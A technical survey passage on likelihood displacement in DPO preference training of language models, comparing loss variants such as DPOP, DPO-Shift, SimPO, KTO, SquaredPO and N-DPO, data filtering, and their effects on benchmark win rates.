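Many of the outliers have little to do with content. Full stops, line breaks, commas and "the" are among the most frequent in Mistral, and line breaks make up almost a fifth of those in OLMo. The end-of-text marker also appears repeatedly. Part of the displacement therefore seems to reflect changes in formatting and perhaps a tendency to write longer answers, though the outliers also include many ordinary words.

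Im and colleagues conclude that displacement affects a limited number of tokens and that this explains why outputs improve. This is plausible, but it depends on how likely those tokens were originally. A drop in a token's probability from 0.0001 to almost nothing hardly changes the model's writing, while a drop from 0.5 to almost nothing makes the model continue differently about half the time. The log-ratios do not distinguish these cases, so the evidence shows only that outputs improved when the drops in probability were concentrated in a few tokens.

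The improvement also does not show that the displacement was harmless. N-DPO, a version of DPO that penalises changes in the pair's combined probability, had higher length-adjusted win rates and better average benchmark scores than DPO in all three models. It also normalises for length and was run with different values of β, so reduced displacement may not be the only reason for its better results.

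### Using displacement deliberately

Tang and colleagues use displacement to make models more faithful to documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant text and gives it to the model with the user's question, but the model sometimes ignores the text and answers from what it learnt in training.

The method needs no human labels. The model generates two answers to each question, one with the document and one without it. The answer generated with the document becomes the preferred response, and the other becomes the dispreferred response. DPO then trains the model on about 800 such pairs, with the document present for both responses.

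The likelihoods of both the preferred and dispreferred answers fell during training, but the models' answers improved. On NQ-Swap, a benchmark of questions paired with documents that contradict the model's memory, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 67.8% to 86.7% for Mistral-7B. Tang and colleagues explain that the preferred answer was itself a mixture of the document and the model's memory, so a better model should assign it a lower likelihood.

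One experiment used MemoTrap, which asks for familiar sayings with unfamiliar endings, to find out where the probability went. For example, one prompt asks the model to end "If you want a thing done right, do it" with the word "right". After training, the requested word tended to gain probability and the familiar one ("yourself") to lose it, with a correlation of −0.58 between the two changes. The probabilities of other words barely changed.

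This is weaker evidence for benign displacement than it seems. If two words together have most of the probability at one position, their probabilities must move in roughly opposite directions, because all the probabilities at that position sum to one. Ordinary preference learning would also favour words from the document over words from memory, even if the preferred answers had become more likely.

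Tang and colleagues went further and multiplied the log-ratio of the dispreferred response by a factor λ greater than 1:

−log σ(β × log-ratio of y_w − λβ × log-ratio of y_l)

In terms of the disentanglement band, this lowers the ratio of weights from 1 to 1/λ. If the two gradients are aligned, the preferred response loses more likelihood, or gains less, for a given push on the dispreferred one. Compared with λ = 1, the larger λ improved all eight faithfulness and answer-quality scores for Llama-3-8B, six of eight for Mistral-7B and five of eight for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama and Qwen were also tested separately on instruction following, and both scored slightly lower.

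Changing λ directly alters the gradient, which most studies of outputs do not do. But it also penalises answers from memory more heavily, which could improve faithfulness whatever happens to the likelihood of the preferred response. The experiment therefore shows that a stronger downward push is often useful here, but not that the fall in the preferred response's likelihood causes the improvement.

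### Decline with longer training

DPO can improve a model's outputs and then worsen them within a single run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each with seven values of β. SLiC stops increasing the margin once it reaches a set value. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

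As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The 6.9-billion-parameter models with a weak KL constraint wrote their best summaries after about a quarter of one pass through the data. This pattern is over-optimisation, in which further progress on the training objective makes the outputs worse. It was less severe with IPO and in the larger models.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted the win rate against the average implicit reward of preferred responses held out from training. Again the win rate rose at first as these responses became less likely, then fell once the decline passed a certain point. They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement.

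The data support the first half of that conclusion, but the second half is too strong because the study shows only that the two quantities move together. Both change as the policy moves away from the reference model, so a rise and fall plotted against one would look similar plotted against the other. N-DPO is also a counterexample, since in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it improved the answers while keeping the preferred responses about as likely as before.

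When Pipano and colleagues trained a model on Reddit summaries with DPO for four epochs, its win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Most preferred responses that began to lose probability during the run kept losing it. With SquaredPO, a loss they designed to limit displacement, likelihoods fell much less and the win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%.

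This is better evidence than a correlation within one loss, because changing the loss altered both outcomes. But a model that had hardly changed would also be expected to have a win rate near 50%. SquaredPO may have prevented the decline by limiting how much the model changed overall, so the preferred likelihood might not be the cause.

High likelihoods do not guarantee good performance either. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes a study in which higher likelihoods did not reliably accompany better performance and sometimes accompanied worse. To decide when to stop training, developers have to test samples of the model's writing.

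### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

A DPO-trained model can still give many dispreferred responses a higher probability than the preferred ones. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has at least as high a probability as the other. Most of the publicly available models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B after DPO scored 42%, or 54% with each log-probability divided by the response's length. Their median estimates suggest it would have scored about 98% with perfect optimisation.

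Length explains part of this result. Preferred responses are often longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities, so a score below 50% does not mean that the model tends to write bad answers.

The remaining ranking errors come largely from the reference model. Suppose it gives the dispreferred response a log-probability c higher than the preferred one. To rank the pair correctly, the policy must raise the preferred response's log-probability relative to the dispreferred one's by at least c, at which point the loss on the pair is −log σ(βc). For c = 30 and β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.049. Training usually ends before the loss falls that far. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had changed order by the time the validation loss was lowest.

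This analysis identifies a cause in the loss, but that cause is not displacement. If both log-probabilities fall by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, so a model can still rank a pair correctly after both have fallen a long way. Razin and colleagues also treat displacement and incorrect ranking as distinct. The loss compares the two responses' relative likelihood with that under the reference model, so Chen and colleagues' description of DPO as directly optimising ranking accuracy is only approximately true.

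Ranking accuracy is correlated with output quality, but the correlation reverses during training. Early in the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still falling. Chen and colleagues speculate that increasing the margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

Later tests mostly use a different measure, reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Im and colleagues, who divided the log-ratios by length, found that their DPO-trained models scored between 71% and 81% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the training dataset, but only between 53% and 60% on HH-RLHF. DPO therefore often moves relative likelihoods in the right direction on data like that used in training, though it may not move them far enough to correct the ranking. But high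 reward accuracy does not guarantee good writing. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation, reward accuracy had no discernible relationship with win rate among models of the same size.

### Diversity and repetition

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites two 2024 studies, by Kirk and colleagues and by Padmakumar and He, as evidence that RLHF and DPO both make a model's responses less diverse than the base model's. A comparison with the base model also includes any diversity lost before DPO, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Karouzos and colleagues found that some model families lost the most diversity during SFT and others during DPO.

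The squeezing effect would reduce diversity because it moves probability to the model's top choices. The rise in the greedy tokens' log-probabilities in Ren and Sutherland's experiments is consistent with this. But the RLHF objective can also reduce diversity without squeezing. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a policy that simply maximises reward can put all its probability on one of several equally good responses without lowering its expected reward.

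The KL penalty removes that problem, because the optimal policy keeps equally good responses in the same proportions as the reference model. But when β is small, the optimal policy still magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. Under the optimal policy, the better one is 1.2 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and 7.4 times as likely at β = 0.1. A perfectly optimised policy would therefore also write less varied text, so a measured loss of diversity is not evidence of displacement. None of these studies separates the two causes.

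There is even less evidence about repetition. More concentrated predictions could make a model repeat itself, because a model that nearly always writes its most likely token can get caught in a loop. The repeated "when" in the original DPO paper came from the unlikelihood baseline, not from DPO, so it is not evidence of this effect.

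## Changes to the loss that protect the preferred response

Most proposed remedies keep DPO's two gradients and change how much each one counts. A training step then moves the parameters in the direction

d_w × g_w − d_l × g_l

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and d_w and d_l are their weights. DPO sets both weights to βσ(−βm), where m is the margin. To first order, the preferred response keeps its likelihood and the dispreferred one gains none if the ratio d_w/d_l lies within the disentanglement band, which runs from 1.25 to 1.8 in the earlier example with |g_w|² = 4, |g_l|² = 9 and g_w·g_l = 5. Chen and colleagues derived the weights for many published losses, which makes the methods easier to compare.

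Below, a_w and a_l stand for the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses.

### Pushing harder on the preferred response

The simplest change adds an SFT loss on the preferred response:

L = L_DPO − α log π_θ(y_w|x)

Cho and colleagues credit this idea to three papers from 2024, one of them Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 model. CPO uses the same extra term but has no reference model. The weights become

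d_w = βσ(−βm) + α and d_l = βσ(−βm)

so the ratio is 1 + α/(βσ(−βm)), which grows as the margin grows. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.02, the ratio is 1.4 at the start of training and 5.2 at a margin of 30. In the example, the dispreferred response starts to gain likelihood once the ratio passes 1.8, and above 4 the margin itself shrinks. A value of α that works well early in training can therefore be too large later.

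Cho and colleagues make a similar objection. At β = 0.1 and α = 1, which they describe as common settings, the SFT part of d_w is at least ten times the DPO part. They also mapped this loss as they had mapped DPO's. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the map looked much like DPO's. At 1, the loss favoured a high likelihood for the preferred response, and at 10 it favoured policies far from the reference model. However, the comparison of α with β depends on whether the SFT term is summed or averaged over tokens. If a developer averages it over a 200-token response, α = 1 adds only 0.005 to d_w, and the starting ratio is 1.1.

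DPOP (DPO-Positive), which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* in 2024, acts only when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model:

L = −log σ(β[a_w − a_l − λ max(0, −a_w)])

While a_w is above zero, the DPOP loss equals the DPO loss. Once a_w falls below zero, the gradient weights the preferred response 1 + λ times as heavily as the dispreferred one. The penalty also keeps the pair's gradient large for longer. Suppose β = 0.1, λ = 5 and the log-ratios are −2 for the preferred response and −12 for the dispreferred one. Under DPO, the weight σ(−βm) has dropped from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.27. Under DPOP, the penalty of 10 cancels the margin of 10, so the weight is back at 0.5 and the loss is as high as at the start.

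Cho and colleagues argue that DPOP does not solve the problem, because the loss can still approach zero if the dispreferred response becomes unlikely enough. This is correct, but for every unit of log-probability that the preferred response loses, the dispreferred one must now lose 1 + λ units, rather than one, to keep the loss constant. They also say that the penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred response's probability is close to zero. That describes the height of the penalty on a plot of raw probabilities, but the gradient changes by its full amount as soon as a_w drops below zero.

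### Pushing less on the dispreferred response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the dispreferred log-ratio by a number f slightly below 1:

L = −log σ(β[a_w − f × a_l])

The ratio of weights is then 1/f throughout training. Applied to the same example, with the changes in multiples of d_w, this gives:

| f | Ratio | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
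| 1 (DPO) | 1 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.75 | −3.55 | +2.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Compared with a DPO step, a step on the modified loss changes the preferred log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) × g_w·g_l, and the margin by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) × (g_w·g_l − |g_l|²). The proof treats σ as equal under both losses, which is exact only at the start of training. They measured both quantities for a Llama 3-8B model after SFT, on test pairs from UltraFeedback. A lower f would have helped the preferred response in 71.4% of pairs and reduced the growth of the margin in 81.7%. On average, the reduction in the margin's growth was several times the gain for the preferred response.

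In the training runs, values of f closer to 1 gave lower likelihoods for the preferred responses and higher reward accuracy, as the theorem predicts. Even f = 0.99 made the preferred responses visibly more likely than under DPO, with almost no drop in reward accuracy. The corresponding ratio of 1.01 would hardly change a single step, so the likely reason is that f also changes how the loss responds when both log-ratios fall. If both fall by k, the DPO loss stays the same, but the quantity in square brackets above drops by (1 − f)k, which raises the modified loss.

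For long responses, k can be large. Yang and colleagues report a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out preferred responses with f = 0.95, against 19.0 with DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a typical token was about 4.2 times as likely with f = 0.95 as with DPO. Over 300 tokens, that is a difference of about 430 units of log-probability. At f = 0.95, the loss would penalise a joint fall of that size as much as a 22-unit drop in margin.

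The same reasoning explains why Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text when they tried f = 1.05. At that setting, lowering the likelihood of both responses together reduces the loss, and can do so without limit. Tang and colleagues also used a factor above 1, with mostly better results, but their training set of about 800 pairs may have been too small for such a collapse to develop.

The effect on the quality of answers was small. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored answers out of 10, results for models trained on UltraFeedback were as follows:

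| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Of the 16 constant and changing settings of f, seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the best of 16 settings would probably show some improvement by chance. Yang and colleagues also report higher win rates than DPO when f is close to 1, but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and was told to reward answers close to it. This favours a method that makes the preferred responses more likely, whether or not it makes the answers better.

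Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, limits how much the loss can gain from the dispreferred response. It replaces π_θ(y_l|x) in the DPO loss with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λπ_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x), with λ between 0 and 1

Let X_l be the probability of the dispreferred response y_l divided by its probability under the reference model. The ratio of the weight on raising y_w to the weight on lowering y_l is then 1 + (1 − λ)/(λX_l). At λ = 0.5, this ratio is 2 at the start of training and 11 once y_l is a tenth as likely as it was. A tenfold fall is small for a response of several hundred tokens, so the weight on lowering y_l becomes relatively small early in training, and most of the remaining training raises y_w.

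The mixture can never be smaller than (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x). The preferred response therefore keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability, or half of it at λ = 0.5, as long as the loss on the pair never rises above its starting value. Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with one pair. With many pairs the guarantee is weaker, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises. Cho and colleagues also prove that the loss on a single pair is lowest when the preferred response has a probability of 1, so the optimum of Bounded-DPO can be very far from the reference model.

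ACPO, Huang and colleagues' loss for models that process images, also reduces d_l. It does so only once the margin is large enough, so early training stays close to DPO.

### Dividing by length

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens:

L = −log σ(β/|y_w| × log π_θ(y_w|x) − β/|y_l| × log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

Here |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the preferred and dispreferred responses, and γ is a target that the difference between their scores should exceed. The ratio of the preferred response's weight to the dispreferred response's is |y_l|/|y_w|. When the lengths are equal, each update has the same direction as in DPO, so both likelihoods can still fall. When the preferred response has 300 tokens and the dispreferred one has 200, the ratio is 0.67, compared with 1 in DPO, but the longer response's larger gradient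 may offset its lower weight.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Pythia-2.8B, the likelihoods of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell for much of the SimPO run. Im and colleagues found that SimPO can lower likelihoods further than DPO. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average log-ratio per token was −0.93 after SimPO and −0.30 after DPO. SimPO still had the better length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

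### Scoring each response separately

The losses above, apart from those with an SFT term, depend on a single comparison between the two responses. Other losses have a separate term for each response, so a fall in one likelihood cannot cancel a fall in the other.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), from 2024, learns from responses with individual labels of good or bad and does not need pairs. In the simplified form that Chen and colleagues analyse, the loss for a good and a bad response is

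L = λ_w σ(−a_w) + λ_l σ(a_l)

and the preferred weight is λ_w σ(a_w)σ(−a_w). This is largest when a_w = 0 and shrinks in both directions. At λ_w = 1, it is 0.25 for a preferred response at its reference likelihood and 0.007 for one whose log-ratio has fallen to −5. If updates on other examples push a good response far down, this version of KTO does little to bring it back.

DIL (direct imitation learning), from 2025, treats preference training as imitation of the preferred responses. Its binary cross-entropy version, DIL-BCE, uses the weights

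d_w = σ(−a_w) and d_l = σ(a_l)

As the preferred response becomes less likely, d_w rises towards 1, and as the dispreferred response becomes less likely, d_l falls towards 0. Both changes work against displacement.

The next table compares the ratio of weights at the start of training with the ratio after the log-ratios fall to −2 and −12. The settings are illustrative, with β = 0.1 where the loss uses it.

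| Loss | Ratio at the start | Ratio after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 0.02 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| DPOP, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| SimPO, equal lengths | 1 | 1 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 163,000 |
| KTO, λ_w = λ_l | 1 | 17,000 |
| DIL-BCE | 1 | 143,000 |

The very large ratios mean that the push on the dispreferred response has almost stopped. Training on the preferred response may then raise both likelihoods until d_l is large enough to have a noticeable effect again.

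Chen and colleagues observed the intended pattern when they used DIL-BCE in Mistral-7B. The dispreferred responses lost likelihood, while the preferred ones stayed mostly stable. Having a separate term for each response does not guarantee this pattern. DDRO, a related loss, uses d_w = 1 and d_l = X_l/(2 − X_l), and in Pythia-2.8B its ratio lay outside the disentanglement band. Its formula also has a weakness, because d_l becomes infinite as the dispreferred response approaches twice its reference likelihood. A 200-token response reaches that point if the likelihood of each token rises by an average of only 0.35%.

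Methods that kept likelihoods stable did not always score better than DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, DIL-BCE kept the likelihoods fairly steady but averaged 43.7 over six benchmarks, compared with 44.8 for DPO.

### Balancing the gradients

In the paper that introduced gradient entanglement, Yuan and colleagues suggested dividing each gradient by its own length before subtracting. The update direction becomes

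g_w/|g_w| − g_l/|g_l|

If ρ is the cosine between the gradients, the preferred log-probability changes in proportion to |g_w|(1 − ρ) and the dispreferred one in proportion to −|g_l|(1 − ρ). To first order, then, the preferred log-probability cannot fall and the dispreferred one cannot rise. In the example, the changes are +0.33 and −0.5. This guarantee covers only the pair in the update, so updates on other pairs can still lower the preferred response's likelihood.

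Reward calibration, from Chen and colleagues, applies the same principle to any loss of this kind. It multiplies the preferred gradient by √(r*/r) and divides the dispreferred gradient by the same factor, without changing the value of the loss. Here r is the loss's current ratio of weights, and r* = |g_l|/|g_w| is the target ratio. For DPO in the example, r = 1 and r* = 1.5, so the method multiplies the preferred gradient by 1.22 and the dispreferred gradient by 0.82.

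Computing exact gradient lengths would require extra passes through the whole network, so the method estimates them from the output layer, or from the last trainable layers when most of the model is frozen. It also uses running averages of both ratios, so it may correct an unusual pair poorly. The method increased training time by about 3% on average for Mistral-7B and 18% for the much smaller Pythia-410M.

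Calibration mostly changed the likelihood curves as intended. In both Pythia models, DPO alone lowered the likelihood of both preferred and dispreferred responses. With calibration, the likelihood of preferred responses mostly held steady while that of dispreferred responses fell. The change was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO alone had lowered the preferred likelihood only slowly. The table shows average benchmark scores for DPO after one pass through UltraFeedback.

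| Model | DPO | DPO with reward calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (four benchmarks) | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Mistral-7B (six benchmarks) | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (six benchmarks) | 44.8 | 45.3 |

Mistral's 12-point gain should not count as evidence that preventing displacement helps. Calibration only avoided a collapse from the baseline score of 36.1, and after two epochs DPO scored 36.8 without calibration and 36.9 with it. A damaged checkpoint or a failed evaluation seems a more likely cause of the collapse than displacement, because the uncalibrated DPO and DDRO runs had identical scores on three benchmarks, two of them close to random guessing, yet the DPO model did as well as the others on grade-school mathematics.

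The Pythia result is more convincing. Calibration also added 2.3 points there to both IPO and SimPO, losses under which the preferred responses had become less likely. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, the calibrated DPO model had a win rate of 70.6%, apparently against its uncalibrated counterpart. The corresponding figure for DIL-BCE, which had less displacement to correct, was 51.4%.

### SquaredPO

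Pipano and colleagues derived SquaredPO from their theory of f-divergences by choosing f(t) = (log t)²/2. The loss is

L = −log σ(β a_w/X_w − β a_l/X_l)

where X_w and X_l are the exponentials of the log-ratios. They describe it as DPO with an adaptive β for each response. When the preferred response loses likelihood, X_w shrinks and its effective β grows, which they expect to counteract the fall.

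Differentiating the loss suggests another reason why displacement is smaller. The weight on the dispreferred response is

d_l = βσ(−u) × (1 − a_l)/X_l

where u is the quantity inside σ in the loss. Take β = 0.01, the value in their experiments, and suppose the preferred response stays at its reference likelihood. SquaredPO at first pushes the dispreferred response down much harder than DPO does. Once a_l reaches −6, however, u is about 24 and the push is several million times weaker than DPO's. Training on the pair has in effect stopped. Under DPO with the same β, σ(−βm) is still 0.4 at a margin of 40.

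The formula also has a drawback. Because a/X is largest at a = 1, the loss pushes a preferred response's likelihood back down once it is more than e (about 2.7) times its likelihood under the reference model. If a dispreferred response passes that point, the loss pushes its likelihood further up.

In the four-epoch runs on Reddit summaries described earlier, preferred responses still lost some likelihood on average under SquaredPO. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, only 4.2% kept losing likelihood in every later epoch, compared with nearly all under DPO. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO had similar length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% and 29.6%), and both scored 7.92 on MT-Bench.

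SquaredPO did better than DPO only when training continued, as DPO's win rate against the starting model fell and SquaredPO's held steady. After four epochs, χPO, an earlier loss that adds a further penalty alongside KL, had a win rate of 48.3%, between the other two. Since SquaredPO stops training on a pair much sooner, a fair test would include DPO with early stopping or a larger β. SquaredPO's settings were not tuned, so it might do better than these figures suggest.

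### Penalising changes in the pair's total probability

N-DPO, from Im and colleagues, averages log-probabilities over tokens in the DPO loss and adds the penalty

λ × [log(P_θ/P_ref)]²

P_θ is the sum of the two responses' length-normalised probabilities under the policy, and P_ref is the same sum under the reference model. A response's length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If P_θ has fallen below P_ref, the penalty pushes the probabilities of both responses up, which raises d_w and lowers d_l. If P_θ has risen above P_ref, the penalty does the reverse. An SFT term, by contrast, keeps raising the preferred response's probability however high it already is.

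The penalty is weak at first. Suppose the two responses have equal lengths and equal normalised probabilities, and the sum of those probabilities has fallen by 40%. With β = 3 and λ = 0.025, the settings for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio d_w/d_l is only 1.02 while the DPO weight σ is still 0.5, and 1.27 once σ has dropped to 0.036. The penalty therefore acts mainly on pairs that the model already separates well.

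In Llama, the preferred responses kept roughly their original likelihood under N-DPO. An ablation with λ = 0 measured what the penalty adds to length normalisation. The penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate from 20.2% to 22.1% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 28.5% to 29.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 8.0% for OLMo-7B-SFT. These gains are consistent but small, and the N-DPO scores differ by up to 4.4 points between the ablation and the main comparison, which is more than any of the gains.

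The penalty was also added to SimPO. In Llama, the dispreferred responses became much less likely while the likelihood of the preferred ones changed little, yet the length-adjusted win rate fell from 26.7% to 25.5%. Average scores on benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning improved.

### Do models write better when the preferred response stays likely?

A higher likelihood for the preferred response does not reliably improve a model's answers. In the broadest comparison, Im and colleagues also trained the three models from their DPO experiments with other losses. Each cell shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change in points on the seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

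| Loss | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |
| SimPO | 26.3%, −3.3 | 26.7%, +1.1 | 5.2%, −0.7 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |

The SFT term and DPOP, both from 2024, act most directly on the preferred response. Every model trained with either one gave worse answers than the same model trained with DPO. DPOP preserved benchmark scores, but it seems to have done so largely by keeping the models from learning, since their win rates were no higher than before training.

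The poor result for Llama with the SFT term needs more caution because it may reflect a bad choice of settings. On AlpacaEval 1, an easier test, this model has a win rate of 76.4% in the main comparison, but an appendix reports 93.5% for the same method, which is higher than DPO's score. The model in the main comparison also had a reward accuracy of only 37.7% on UltraFeedback, so for most pairs training had raised the dispreferred response relative to the preferred one. We would expect this if α was far too large.

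N-DPO beat DPO on both measures in all three models, but its success is hard to attribute to higher likelihoods. The average log-ratio per token was −0.48 after N-DPO and −0.30 after DPO in Mistral, and −0.38 and −0.16 in OLMo. Unless these averages include many dispreferred responses, which is unclear from the paper, N-DPO produced more displacement than DPO in these two models and still gave better answers. It also used about three times DPO's learning rate.

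Chen and colleagues' results for Pythia-2.8B give more support to protecting the preferred response. Without calibration, the four losses under which both likelihoods tended to fall (DPO, IPO, SimPO and a token-weighted version of DPO) had the lowest average scores, between 26.5 and 27.1. DDRO scored highest at 29.6, followed by CPO at 29.2. Neither showed the pattern that reward calibration is meant to produce, and under CPO both likelihoods tended to rise. Calibrating DDRO lowered its score to 28.3. In this small model, avoiding a fall in the preferred response's likelihood seems to have mattered more than making the two likelihoods move apart.

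## Changes to the data and the training procedure

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and change the data or the training procedure. They can drop some pairs, take the responses from another source, prepare the model differently before DPO or stop training earlier. These choices change the gradients that go into the update formula.

### Filtering by CHES score

Razin and colleagues tried filtering in their refusal experiment, where DPO had made two models more likely to answer unsafe requests. They ranked the training pairs by length-normalised CHES score, a measure of how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, and kept only the 5% with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates, and raised them more than training on all the pairs with an SFT term added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more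 lowered refusal rates, as training on the full dataset had.

The limit of about 15% is plausibly due to the kinds of pairs the filter keeps. Both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, so fewer than 30% can have contained one refusal and one compliant answer. These mixed pairs tended to have the lowest CHES scores, so a strict filter keeps mostly mixed pairs, while a looser one also keeps pairs of two refusals. A developer who already has a judge's labels could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only the mixed pairs, without computing CHES. Training on far fewer pairs would also limit the damage, but it would not explain why refusal rates rose.

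Training on pairs of "gold" responses, written by other models and labelled by people, did not lower refusal rates either. This supports the paper's advice to choose pairs with clearly distinct responses, although the gold data differed from the original data in its labels as well as its responses.

CHES filtering did not help with general instruction following. When Pang and colleagues applied it to UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.4% after training on all the pairs, 8.1% with 90% of them and 6.2% with half. The standard error for DPO was about 1.3 points, so removing a tenth of the pairs may have made no real difference. Removing half probably did lower the score, but losing that much data could do that whichever pairs were removed.

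### Other uses for small-margin pairs

Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult if its two responses have similar quality ratings. They propose keeping difficult pairs but training on them with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the largest rating gap to the smallest and applies DPO in that order. When it reaches pairs with a gap below 0.5 points, it switches to SFT on the preferred responses. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs fall below this threshold.

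| Training of Llama-3-8B | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

MixDPO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral-7B (7.7% against 5.1%, adjusted for length), but with Llama it did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard (16.6% against 20.4%). The gains depend heavily on the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 1.5, about half the pairs go to SFT and the model is hardly better than before training.

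In another test, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs and SFT on easier ones. The raw win rate was still 30.3%, but the length-adjusted rate fell to 8.7%, slightly below DPO's. Most of the higher raw win rate may therefore come from the sorting, or from a final round of SFT on any preferred responses, rather than from the difficult pairs.

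There is better evidence that DPO should not train on ties. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings, its length-adjusted win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% for highly rated pairs and 2.9% for poorly rated ones. Displacement could have caused the drop, but so could the labels, which are close to random when two responses are equally good.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen and colleagues use a third definition of a difficult pair: the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3. They first run DPO on the other pairs. They then train on the difficult ones with ComPO, a method that is "zeroth-order" because it computes no gradients. For each pair, ComPO does the following:

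- It adds small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer, one at a time, between 1,600 and 1,800 times.
- It checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred response less likely. A change passes only if it does both.
- It adds up the changes that passed, subtracts those that failed, and discards the smallest entries of the result.
- It moves the weights a short way in that direction, provided that more than 20% of the changes passed.

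A change that lowers both likelihoods fails the check, even if it widens the margin. This is the main difference from DPO. A small random change z to the output layer passes if g_w·z is positive and g_l·z is negative, where both gradients are taken with respect to that layer. Before ComPO discards the smallest entries, the average passing change therefore points along g_w/|g_w| − g_l/|g_l|. This is the direction of the normalised update that Yuan and colleagues suggested, so ComPO can be seen as a noisy way to estimate it.

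The 20% rule leaves out many of the pairs most likely to cause displacement. If ρ is the cosine between the two gradients, a random change passes with probability arccos(ρ)/360°. This probability is below 20% when ρ is above about 0.31, so the method skips those pairs. At ρ = 0.83, for example, only about 9% of random changes pass.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without difficult pairs | Followed by ComPO |
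|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

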